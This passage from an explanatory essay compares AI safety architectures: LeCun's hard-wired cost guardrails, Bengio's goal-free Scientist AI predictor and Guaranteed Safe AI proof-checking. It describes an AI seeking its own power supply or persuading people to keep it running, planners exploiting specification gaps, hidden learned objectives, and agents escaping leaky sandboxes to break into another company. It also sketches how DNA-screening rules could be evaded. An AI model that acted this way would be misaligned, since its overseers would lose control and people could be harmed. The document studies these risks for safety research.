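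The same accident could happen for other reasons. If the guardrail counted only injuries from moving machinery, the planner would choose B even with a perfect world model, because of a specification-intent gap. Or the gas might make the worker ill ten years later. A planner that simulates one day ahead would then depend on the critic to estimate the later cost. The critic has learned only from the states and costs in its memory, so if none of them involved this gas, the architecture doesn't ensure that its estimate is accurate.

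What the intrinsic cost measures can also change even though its formula is fixed, because its inputs come from perception and the world model, which both keep learning. Suppose the fortieth number in the state shows whether a person is in pain, and a guardrail penalises high values. After further training, that number might show how brightly lit the room is. The guardrail would then keep the robot out of bright rooms and have no effect when a person is in pain.

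LeCun's design makes a worse version of this problem possible because learning signals from the cost can flow back into perception. If training used these signals to lower the cost, perception could learn to register less pain. Engineers could prevent both problems by freezing the part of perception that supplies the guardrails' input, but that part could then no longer learn to recognise new kinds of harm.

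### Why a planner finds gaps that a kernel does not

A verified program can also have a faulty specification. IronFleet's, for example, was missing a requirement. But programs such as IronFleet and the seL4 kernel do not search for actions that their specifications wrongly allow. They run the same code whether or not the specification has a gap, so a gap does damage only if ordinary use reaches it or an attacker finds it.

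A planner compares many possible actions and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost. It therefore favors actions whose predicted cost is lower than their true cost. In the tank example, it picks plan B because of the error about the gas.

More search makes this worse. Suppose the world model overlooks the harm in only one of every 1,000 harmful plans, and that the harmful plans are all quicker than the best safe one. If the planner considers $n$ harmful plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

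$$1 - 0.999^n.$$

If a world model catches 99.9% of harmful plans and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is about 1% for 10 harmful plans, 63% for 1,000, and more than 99.99% for 10,000. Whenever it misses one, the planner prefers that plan to every safe plan. These numbers are only illustrative, because similar plans tend to share errors. But a test on randomly chosen plans can be misleading, since a model that catches 99.9% of harmful plans may still let the planner choose a harmful one almost every time.

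LeCun's slides also allow a more cautious planner, which considers several plausible futures for each plan and judges the plan by the worst of them. If even one of those futures included the gas, plan B would fail. This helps with harms that appear in at least one predicted future, but not with a harm that the world model leaves out of all of them. It can also make a system useless. A robot that carries crates might reject every plan, because it could always drop a crate on somebody's foot.

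Another option, which the 2022 paper also mentions, is to penalise plans whose results are hard to predict. This conflicts with curiosity, another drive LeCun proposes. In the conversation with Manyika, he argues that an intelligent system should try actions whose outcome it is unsure of, as babies do when they throw toys from a high chair to see if they fall. But a system running a chemical plant could cause harm by experimenting with gases in this way. Engineers would need to specify which experiments are safe, and that again requires predicting harm.

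### Byrnes's critique

The most detailed criticism of the proposal is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023). Byrnes accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable and kind AI, but only if someone works out what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's 2022 paper describes this in a few phrases about empathy and company, without giving any code.

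Byrnes argues that some of the suggested drives would make control harder. If a low battery counts as hunger and the system predicts that people might not recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by persuading them or by securing its own power supply. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. Removing these three drives would not be enough, because a system designing a better solar cell also benefits from resources and from staying switched on. Treating the system well would not make it kind, either. Byrnes compares such a system to a sociopath, who feels hunger and pain like anyone else but does not return kindness for its own sake.

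Byrnes had to guess how engineers might build the empathy term in order to examine it. People would watch video from the robot and rate, from 1 to 10, such things as whether those nearby are joyful, whether they are praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain. A network would learn to predict the ratings, and engineers would freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. But the network might give the best possible ratings to a room full of people who are strapped to beds on a permanent heroin drip and thanking the robot for it.

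The frozen network also has to rate scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to judge plans unlike any in its memory. The planner makes both problems harder by searching for unusually good scores. In one of Byrnes's examples, a system learns that films of happy people lower its cost. It starts making its own films and learns that certain odd visual textures lower the cost further. Nobody has rated such films, so the network hasn't been trained to recognize them as worthless.

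Byrnes admits that these examples depend on a guess about the design. In LeCun's paper, the intrinsic cost is computed from the system's description of the world, not from raw video, so a system with good perception might distinguish a happy person from a film of one. The broader objection still holds, because that description is also learned and can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Humans are some evidence that a solution exists, since people have innate drives and are often kind. But people also put their own interests first, and nobody knows how to write down the drives that make them kind.

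One could answer that LeCun wrote a position paper, which leaves every module vague. Byrnes replies that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and gave only a few sentences on why it would care about people, nobody would treat that as a detail to settle later. This seems right for systems as capable as those LeCun hopes to build, though the problem is much less urgent for a crate-carrying robot that people can switch off.

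### Guardrails as an engineering problem

LeCun regards these difficulties as ordinary engineering problems and has long argued that people will refine guardrails gradually, as they did with jet engines. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. LeCun's reasoning, according to a Korean-language report (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*), is that AI advances step by step in many fields, so a system able to dominate humanity cannot appear suddenly. According to 金融界, LeCun expects future systems to check safety constraints before acting but concedes that this will not be simple to achieve.

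The comparison with aircraft is reasonable for failures that people survive, notice and understand. After the Warsaw crash, investigators could trace the delay in braking to a rule. Engineers could improve the crate robot's guardrails in the same way. They would presumably do so between versions, since LeCun wants nobody to be able to alter the intrinsic cost of a running system.

Refinement works less well for a strong planner than for an aircraft, because a planner searches again under each repaired rule and may find another gap. The disagreement with Byrnes therefore depends largely on whether early failures will be small and visible. If LeCun is right about gradual progress, engineers may have many chances to learn from those failures. But a system that can predict how people will react may also find plans whose harm people do not notice.

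LeCun blames recent incidents with AI agents on poor containment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" in an interview published on 1 October (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The agents were supposed to stay in sandboxes, which are closed-off environments for running software, but LeCun said these were "leaky and horribly designed". An OpenAI safety researcher made a similar complaint that week about AI laboratories' grasp of security.

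This may well be the right diagnosis of the break-in, and better sandboxes would help whatever the agents' goals are. But a sandbox is an enforcement layer outside the model, so its failure isn't evidence that a hard-wired cost inside the model would work. LeCun also said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If so, the incident illustrates the problem with objectives, since presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack another company.

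LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has so far published more about its aims than about its guardrails. On its website, it promises open publications and open-source software and lists industrial control, robotics and healthcare as intended uses, but it gives no formula for a guardrail. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints from LeCun's circle in late May that supported the approach to training world models but also showed that current models remain brittle. A French report from September, Begeek's *World models* (2026), found that AMI Labs and its competitors were silent about their products, probably to avoid helping rivals.

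LeCun told Manyika that an unpublished advance is not research, because without outside criticism people can fool themselves. By that standard, the case for hard-wired safety needs a published cost function that other researchers can attack with their strongest planners.

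## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals

LeCun's planner needs an objective that people can trust, and nobody has published one. Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero hopes to avoid this problem with Scientist AI, a proposed system that would have no objective for how the world should be. It would only estimate how likely statements are to be true, much as a climate model forecasts drought regardless of what anyone wants.

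*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the hidden goals of current models to two sources. Models first learn to imitate human text, much of it written by people who want to survive or persuade someone. Further training then rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. Scientist AI's training would include neither the imitation nor these rewards.

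### Recording who said what

The Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. An ordinary language model learns from this sentence to write similar ones. Scientist AI's training data would instead record that the Flat Earth Society stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act, and they call the conversion of raw text into records contextualisation. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements enter the data as plain facts, and these are written in a visibly different syntax.

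The predictor still has to work out which claims are true. Whenever a record reports a claim, training therefore also makes the predictor assign a probability to the claim itself, as part of explaining why somebody made it. Suppose a seller writes that a used car has never been in an accident. For illustration, say that this is true of 70% of such cars, that 95% of sellers write it when it is true, and that 60% write it when it is false. The probability that the car is accident-free is then

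$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.7}{0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3} \approx 0.79.$$

A model that imitates sellers would repeat the claim. Scientist AI should give it a probability of 79%.

This is a small example of a Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement after taking all the evidence into account. In the full design, the posterior is

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $y$ is the statement in question, $x$ is the context and $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ records. The prior $P_0$ expresses what to believe before seeing any data, and it favours theories with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for every statement people might ask about, so a neural network $Q(y \mid x)$ learns to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call the network honest if its answers depend on the prior and the data but not on what would follow from giving them. An honest answer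 can still be wrong.

A second learned component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements such as "the seller repainted the left door". The predictor assigns each one a probability, and the system averages over several sets of suggestions. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) argues that the Explainer doesn't need to be as trustworthy as the predictor, because the predictor evaluates everything it suggests. This resembles having an AI propose mathematical proofs and a program check them, except that here the checker is also a trained network and can make mistakes.

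Contextualisation is so far a list of requirements without an algorithm. Before the paper came out, Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that engineers would classify whole sources, such as a database of proofs, without having to judge each statement. A larger uncertainty is whether the factual syntax will work outside the fields that supply the facts. Most of the plain facts would come from mathematics, computing and science, but people will also ask about politics and psychology, where the data are almost all claims. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to generalise to these subjects, since a single fact can explain what many different people say, but they present this as an assumption that engineers should test.

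### The code that acts and the guardrail that refuses

The predictor only returns probabilities. Ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, selects the queries, runs searches or other tools, and releases the answers. People can read this code, so they can find any goals it contains.

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the predictor how likely a certain harm would be with the answer and without it. If these probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_0$, the guardrail withholds the answer whenever

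$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \;\ge\; \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that people choose. The left-hand side is the rise in the log-odds of harm. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% scores 0.69, so the guardrail withholds it. An answer that raises the risk to only 0.11% scores about 0.10 and goes out.

Designers describe the harm in ordinary language, such as "the system copies its weights to an outside server." They don't need a formula for it, which is an advantage over methods that verify neural networks. If a description is ambiguous, an honest predictor should spread its probability over the possible readings, so a plausible harmful reading raises the estimated risk.

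The rule assumes that staying silent is safe, which may be false if a doctor is asking about an emergency. It is also applied to one answer at a time. If a hundred answers each raised the log-odds by 0.1 and these increases added up, a risk of 0.1% would grow to about 96%, even though every answer had passed the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that engineers must check or assume that this doesn't happen.

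### An earlier bound for a cautious guardrail

A guardrail can allow for uncertainty by consulting many theories of the world at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves a bound for this case. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at every moment and for every proposed action,

$$\text{true probability of harm} \;\le\; \max_i \frac{P(i \mid \text{data}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)}{\delta\, P(i^*)}.$$

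Here $i^*$ is the true theory and $P(i^*)$ is its probability before any data. The proof uses the fact that the chance of the true theory's probability ever falling below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. As long as it stays above that level, the true theory's entry in the formula is at least as large as the true probability of harm, so the maximum is too.

In the chemical plant example from LeCun's design, the planner chose a cleaning agent because its world model predicted no gas. Suppose a guardrail assigns 99.9% probability to the theory that nothing will happen and 0.1% to a theory of a gas-producing reaction, which predicts an injury with 90% probability. The largest product is then 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. If the true theory had a prior probability of 10% and $\delta$ is 5%, the guardrail divides this product by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which gives a bound of 18% on the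 probability of harm. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would therefore reject the cleaning agent, although the leading theory predicts no harm.

However, the theorem assumes that the true theory is among those considered. If the guardrail has no theory that includes the reaction, the guarantee doesn't apply. Adding more theories makes this assumption more likely to hold but weakens the bound. With a million equally likely theories, the guardrail would have to multiply by 20 million instead of 200 and would block almost everything until the data had nearly eliminated every theory that predicts harm.

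Bengio and colleagues keep this assumption in the 2026 paper, but they allow any theory that can be written as a computer program, which makes the assumption much more plausible. Their prior gives exponentially less weight to longer programs, so the older kind of bound would still be weak if the true theory needs a long program.

### Why training must ignore what predictions cause

Suppose many people trust a predictor and ask it whether their bank will fail this month. If it gives a 10% chance, customers stay calm and the risk is 10%. If it gives a 99% chance, they withdraw their money and the risk becomes 99%. Either forecast would be accurate. But if engineers released two versions, one giving each forecast, and kept the one that was right more often, they would keep the one that causes bank runs. Its forecast of failure would be wrong about 1% of the time, while the other version's forecast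 of survival would be wrong about 10% of the time.

Consequence-invariance forbids this kind of selection. Training uses a fixed dataset, and no step may reward or select a predictor for the effects its answers would have once people use them. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. Engineers may later add the outcomes they observe to the data for another training run, as further events for the predictor to explain.

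In the bank example, the scaffold queries the predictor about what would happen if it published 10% and if it published 99%. Publishing either risk estimate would make that estimate accurate, so the scaffold needs a written rule to choose between them, such as preferring the less harmful answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to such what-if questions is still an open problem.

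Developers may find the ban hard to keep over several product generations. A company that withdraws a version after a scandal and retrains with different settings is also selecting predictors by their consequences. The formal rule covers only a single training run, so it would not apply here.

### A number that follows its own forecast

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number $z$ that moves one step left or right at a time. The probability of a step to the right depends on the published forecast. If the predictor forecasts 0.6, the probability becomes 0.6, and the same is true of any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75. A predictor could therefore steer $z$ without ever being wrong. To bring $z$ to 10, the predictor would forecast 0.75 whenever $z$ is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above.

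The formal definition of consequence-invariance rules this out by symmetry. Swapping left and right turns any future of this small world into another that was equally likely beforehand. A consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two alike, so

$$Q(\text{right} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{right} \mid -z).$$

At $z = 0$ this requires a forecast of exactly 0.5, but the steering predictor gives 0.75. It also gives 0.75 at both $z = 5$ and $z = -5$, but those two forecasts should add up to 1.

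Bengio and colleagues state two limits. First, a predictor may steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. If it forecasts 0.25 to the right of 0 and 0.75 to the left, it satisfies the equation and keeps the number near 0. Second, by the same reasoning, it may steer towards 10 from the right of 0 as long as it steers towards −10 from the left.

The protection is also limited by the number of symmetries that turn a harmful event into different but equally likely ones, and the paper does not analyse how many there are. If the line is a closed ring and the starting point is random, every place on the ring is equivalent, so steering towards a particular one becomes impossible. Real harms may have few such counterparts. For example, it's hard to think of a symmetry that exchanges a future in which people control AI for one in which they don't.

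The formal requirement also applies to the training process, not to each predictor it produces, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors anyway. Bengio and colleagues concede that testing a system from outside could hardly confirm that its training met the requirement. Consequence-invariance also doesn't make a predictor useful, since one that answers 50% to every question satisfies it.

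### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training will never reach the exact posterior, so the safety case has to cover imperfect predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior overall. Their central theorem says that at every step of training,

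$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are still random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

The following numbers are invented. They assume two bands and a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of 1,000.

| | Higher loss | Lower loss |
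|---|---|---|
| Dangerous share with random weights | 0.4 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| Largest possible share after training | 0.4 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Training runs that end in this band | 10% | 90% |

The overall chance of a dangerous predictor is at most $0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.94$ in a million. This is below the theorem's bound of 1 in a million (1,000 times 1 in a billion). The proof is the same calculation with any number of bands. If training could multiply the dangerous share by a billion, the bound would be 1 and rule nothing out.

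The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on the two factors, and no one can compute either directly for a real system. Some of the paper's main claims are much better supported than others.

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The two factors together bound the danger | Proved |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band before training | Supported by informal arguments |
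| Training does not concentrate on them | Assumed, with informal support |
| With the exact posterior, the guardrail would keep total risk within the limit | Assumed |
| Statements in factual syntax keep their intended meaning | Assumed |

### Whether dangerous predictors stay rare

The argument that harmful predictors are rare is that serious harm requires many errors that combine to cause it. Suppose Scientist AI checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users with 100 risky messages each, it would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages in the same direction. If each error occurs in 1% of predictors and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

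*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes the same argument with the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a win takes a hundred good moves, random play wins with probability $10^{-200}$. But computers now beat every human at Go because their training rewarded winning. An outcome that is rare at the start can still become likely if training rewards it, so the argument depends heavily on consequence-invariance to remove any such reward.

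Bengio and colleagues say that the chatbot calculation is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independent errors. In a real network, the errors could have a common cause. A single faulty feature that rates every friendly message as harmless might produce all 10,000 errors. The relevant probability would then be the chance that the network learns that feature, which could be 1% or more.

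An appendix to the paper uses a geometric argument instead of assuming independence. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question, and it defines the predictor as dangerous if too much of that direction lies along a few harmful dimensions. Suppose 100 of a million dimensions are harmful, and the predictor is dangerous if they account for at least 1% of the direction's squared length, when their average share is 0.01%. If all directions were equally likely, the appendix's formula would give a probability below $10^{-7{,}800}$ that the predictor is dangerous.

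But errors are more likely in some directions than in others. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the protection can break down if harmful errors lie along directions in which the training loss barely changes. The faulty feature for friendly messages could be an example. They require training to include a minimum share of safety questions, so such a feature should raise the training loss. LawZero presents accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other. The training requirement is a good reason to expect the feature to disappear as training succeeds, but the theorem requires dangerous predictors to be rare at every level of loss, including the high levels where large errors are common.

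The factor $C_{\text{bad}}$ raises a similar doubt. Without a reward for consequences, training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, if they happened to share a trait that it does favour. Training produced an accident of this kind in CoinRun, where an agent rewarded for reaching the coin learned to run to the right. A Scientist AI might likewise become a learned optimiser because searching improves its predictions, and then serve some objective of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to either reveal its objective in the Explainer's statements or make a coordinated set of errors, which the bound already counts. The theorem therefore covers learned optimisers, but how rare they are remains unknown.

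The paper suggests ways to test both factors. Engineers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss, and finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small. They could also check whether anything that guides training, such as the direction of the next adjustment, helps to identify dangerous predictors. Finding nothing would prove little, because random networks almost never predict well, so engineers can't gather enough good predictors to examine by drawing networks at random.

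A simpler result does not depend on the assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$. If enough computing power brings the predictor arbitrarily close to the posterior, and if the guardrail would be adequate with the exact posterior, the system becomes safe in the limit. This result does not guarantee safety for any particular predictor trained for a finite time.

### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem concerns goals that arise inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude several other dangers.

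- **Misuse.** A person can put an honest prediction to harmful use.
- **Honest error.** The theorem measures danger by the posterior and not by what will really happen. If nothing in the data hints that a cleaning agent reacts with a residue, the posterior may rate the plan as safe, and a predictor that agrees with it does not count as dangerous.
- **Agents built on top.** The guarantee covers one predictor. It does not extend to an agent that uses the predictor, or to several predictors that interact.
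- **The choice of harm.** Designers must decide which event the guardrail should prevent. The authors say that a definition able to withstand optimisation "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". They argue that theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and training never optimises for it. This makes a bad definition less dangerous, but the guardrail still won't stop a harm that the definition omits.

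They also leave open part of an older problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what its internal calculations imply when people have no correct answers to train it with. For example, a network might detect from a photograph that someone has reset a car's odometer, yet give the answer a typical buyer would give. With Scientist AI, a user could ask in factual syntax whether the reading is genuine, rather than what a buyer would say.

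In the 2025 talk, Bengio said that this does not fully solve the problem. The system might answer "unknown" even though it contains the information, but with enough data and computing power it should not confidently assert something false. That could be enough for a guardrail, which can treat uncertainty as risk. But the guardrail would fail if "the reading is genuine" gradually came to mean "people would believe the reading". Bengio named this kind of drift when asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, and said it was impossible to rule out completely. The labels in concept bottleneck networks were unreliable in a similar way. Scientist AI could also contain information that no sentence expresses, and questions in ordinary language would not retrieve it.

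### Users who add goals

A few lines of code could turn the predictor into an agent. For each possible action, the code would use the predictor to estimate how likely the action is to make a million dollars, and then carry out the action with the highest probability. The whole system would then have the goal of making a million dollars, even though the predictor would still have no goal.

Bengio accepts this and plans to use it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a future agent that checks both whether an action will achieve the user's goal and whether it will cause harm. Like LeCun's planner, such an agent would tend to pick actions whose harm the predictor underestimates. Bengio concedes that no guardrail will hold against an agent trained specifically to defeat it. He proposes training one network as both agent and guardrail, and keeping the agent away from actions whose risk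 the guardrail cannot estimate reliably. This seems sensible, but the network would have to estimate its own reliability in unusual situations, where such estimates are hardest to get right. Bengio says similar mathematics will cover the agent, but the 2026 paper leaves agents to future work.

The design also cannot stop an owner from removing the guardrail, so Bengio calls for international agreements on how countries develop and use advanced AI. For public access, Fornasiere and colleagues propose that users ask questions only in factual syntax and never ask what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug. But asking whether a given step would produce the drug might satisfy both rules, so preventing misuse would depend heavily on the separate check for harm.

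In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) assessed an earlier version of the proposal. They found that it avoids several weaknesses of current methods, including deception by a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. But they warned that agency might emerge by itself in a sufficiently capable system, and that even a system without goals might manipulate people. They also expected Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would tempt companies to use something else.

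Bengio expects the reverse because he thinks a system trained to find causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Using Scientist AI to monitor another model of similar size would roughly double the computing cost. The extra cost may be acceptable in banking or medicine, but a company in close competition might well refuse to pay it.

### A new kind of training for ordinary networks

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. In the interview, Bengio described two that LawZero planned. One would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would fine-tune an existing model towards Scientist AI and test whether deceptive behaviour declines as the fine-tuning continues.

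In LawZero's early work, most of the open models it tried did worse on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. This makes it harder to tell whether LawZero's new training reduces a model's abilities. LawZero says it is evaluating each component at increasing scale.

Neither experiment needs a new kind of network. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI can use transformers or whatever else works best, and that only the training objective and data processing have to change. The scaffold and the guardrail are part of the architecture, but the guardrail is only as good as the probabilities it receives. The central theorem therefore guarantees that training will probably yield acceptable weights, but it does not hold for all weights. According to Bengio, continuing to train an existing model with the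 Scientist AI objective and data forfeits the mathematical guarantee, even if the model has the same architecture as one trained from scratch.

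## Guaranteed Safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

LawZero's guarantee depends on what training does to a predictor. A related group of proposals would let people use an AI system regardless of what its training had produced. Even if the system had hidden goals, it would have to supply a proof that each action it proposed was safe, and a small program would check the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio co-authored, named and defined this approach.

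### World model, specification and verifier

A Guaranteed Safe AI system needs three parts besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks how well the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

In symbols, a policy $\pi$ chooses each action on the basis of what the system has done and observed so far. The world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. It returns a set because people sometimes know that something could happen without knowing how likely it is. The specification $\psi$ gives each combination of policy and world model a number

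$$\psi(\pi, m) \in [0,1],$$

such as the probability of an accident. The verifier calculates or bounds this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide by collective deliberation how much risk to permit. They also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where it can.

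They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets; 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
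| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 1: improvised tests; 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The top level for world models is easy to reach if the specification doesn't refer to the world, as with the car network's range limit. Scientist AI's guardrail, which relies on a network to interpret a description of harm, would probably be rated level 2 for its specification. A high level for one part can't make up for a low level in another, since a level 9 proof about a level 1 world model is a rigorous proof about a simulator that nobody understands.

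### Checking a proof from an untrusted AI

A very small program can check an AI's proofs, whether they are about software or about the safety of an action. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of a checker for the proof language Metamath written in 300 lines of Python. Because the checker rejects false proofs, a dishonest AI gains nothing by submitting one.

The computer scientist George Necula developed this idea in a 1998 thesis on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it obeys the recipient's rules. When an AI writes the proof, users don't have to trust the AI, but they still have to trust the proof checker, the hardware, the specification and the world model.

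Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong while the system runs. If such signs appear, a simpler backup controller takes over, because switching off a moving car's controller without a replacement would be dangerous.

### Balancing an island's power grid

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. An island's power grid has ten generators and a battery, and its alternating current should stay close to 50 hertz. When a generator fails, the frequency falls until something replaces the lost power. Every half-hour, an AI proposes how much power each generator should supply and how much the battery should hold in reserve.

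**The specification** says that in any half-hour, the probability of the frequency falling below 49.5 hertz must be at most one in a million.

**The world model** makes four claims:

- Before a failure, the frequency is at least 49.9 hertz.
- Each missing megawatt lowers it by at most 0.01 hertz per second.
- The battery replaces the missing power within half a second, if it holds enough.
- Each generator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given half-hour, independently of the others.

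**The verifier** receives a plan in which no generator supplies more than 60 megawatts and the battery can replace 60 megawatts for the whole half-hour. If one generator fails, the lowest possible frequency is

$$49.9 - 0.01 \times 60 \times 0.5 = 49.6,$$

which is within the limit. Two failures might break it, but there are only 45 pairs of generators, so the probability of two or more failures is at most

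$$45 \times \left(\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^2 = 0.45 \text{ in a million}.$$

The AI writes out these steps as a formal proof, and the checker accepts it. If the plan took 100 megawatts from one generator, a single failure could lower the frequency to 49.4 hertz, and the AI could not prove that the plan meets the specification.

A year has 17,520 half-hours, so the proofs limit the total risk to about 0.8% a year. But generators do not always fail independently. In August 2019, a lightning strike in England led to the almost simultaneous loss of a wind farm and a gas-fired power station, and about a million customers lost power. Suppose the island's world model is wrong in this way in one half-hour out of 100,000. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for such cases, and according to it the chance that the model stays right all year is

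$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{17{,}520} \approx 84\%.$$

In the other 16% of years, the proof fails to apply at least once. That risk is much larger than the 0.8% the proof deals with, and engineers could reduce it only by learning more about storms.

### Proofs for DNA machines

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this approach to almost everything that powerful AI could misuse. They call it the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual task as well as a person. In their plan, computer chips would run only programs that come with a proof of safety, and chip factories would sell only such chips. Most deployed programs would be ordinary code rather than neural networks. A neural network would discover a useful method, and AI tools would then turn it into code that people can verify.

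One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus and hires a laboratory to make its DNA. Provable safety could stop the plot at several points. The design software would reject any design not provably safe for humans, the chips would not run uncertified AI, and the DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases the word "only" on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because a computer has a finite number of states, the paper infers that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable AI may find. But the shortest proof of a true property may be too long for any computer to write down, so people can fail to prove a system safe even though it has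 no flaw. The paper's better, more practical argument is that a clever adversary can fake evidence of safety, such as good behaviour during tests, but cannot fake a valid proof.

### Doubts about the world model and the rule

Hatfield-Dodds objects that this framework only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have developers ask directly which threats worry them and why these would or would not materialise. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the DNA proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't even know what all the DNA in humans does.

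Andrew Dickson, another critic, illustrated the difficulty in 2024 with the state of biological simulation. A leading 2022 effort had simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may take years to cause harm. Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a synthesis machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits.

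Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a narrower goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. For example, the machine could reject any order for DNA that shares a run of 50 letters with a listed virus. Engineers can state and verify this rule without simulating the human body. But many different DNA sequences can usually encode the same protein, so an attacker could change a gene's sequence, while keeping its protein the same, until no run of 50 letters matches. If the machine compared proteins instead, the attacker could look for a new protein that does the same damage, so although both rules are precise, neither guarantees that what the machine makes is harmless.

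One of the arguments Dalrymple and colleagues give for world models is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is not convincing, because a poisoner has to predict the effect of only one poison, while the verifier has to predict the effect of everything the machine could make. Their better argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model puts them in writing, so other people can dispute them. For example, a regulator can dispute the assumption that generators fail independently only if somebody has stated it.

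Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. Proofs also don't always require detailed simulation. For example, a weight on a spring can never gain energy by itself, which limits how far it can ever swing. Similarly, engineers design bridges by following tested rules rather than simulating every atom, and an AI that designs bridges could prove that it has followed those rules.

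Omohundro wants to start with infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. This approach works well for bridges and computers, where people have reliable rules to start from. It doesn't help much with an AI that advises a government, because no comparable rules exist for giving such advice. Omohundro also conceded that an AI might build its own hardware somewhere out of reach, and called this problem potentially huge.

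### What AI progress has changed since 2024

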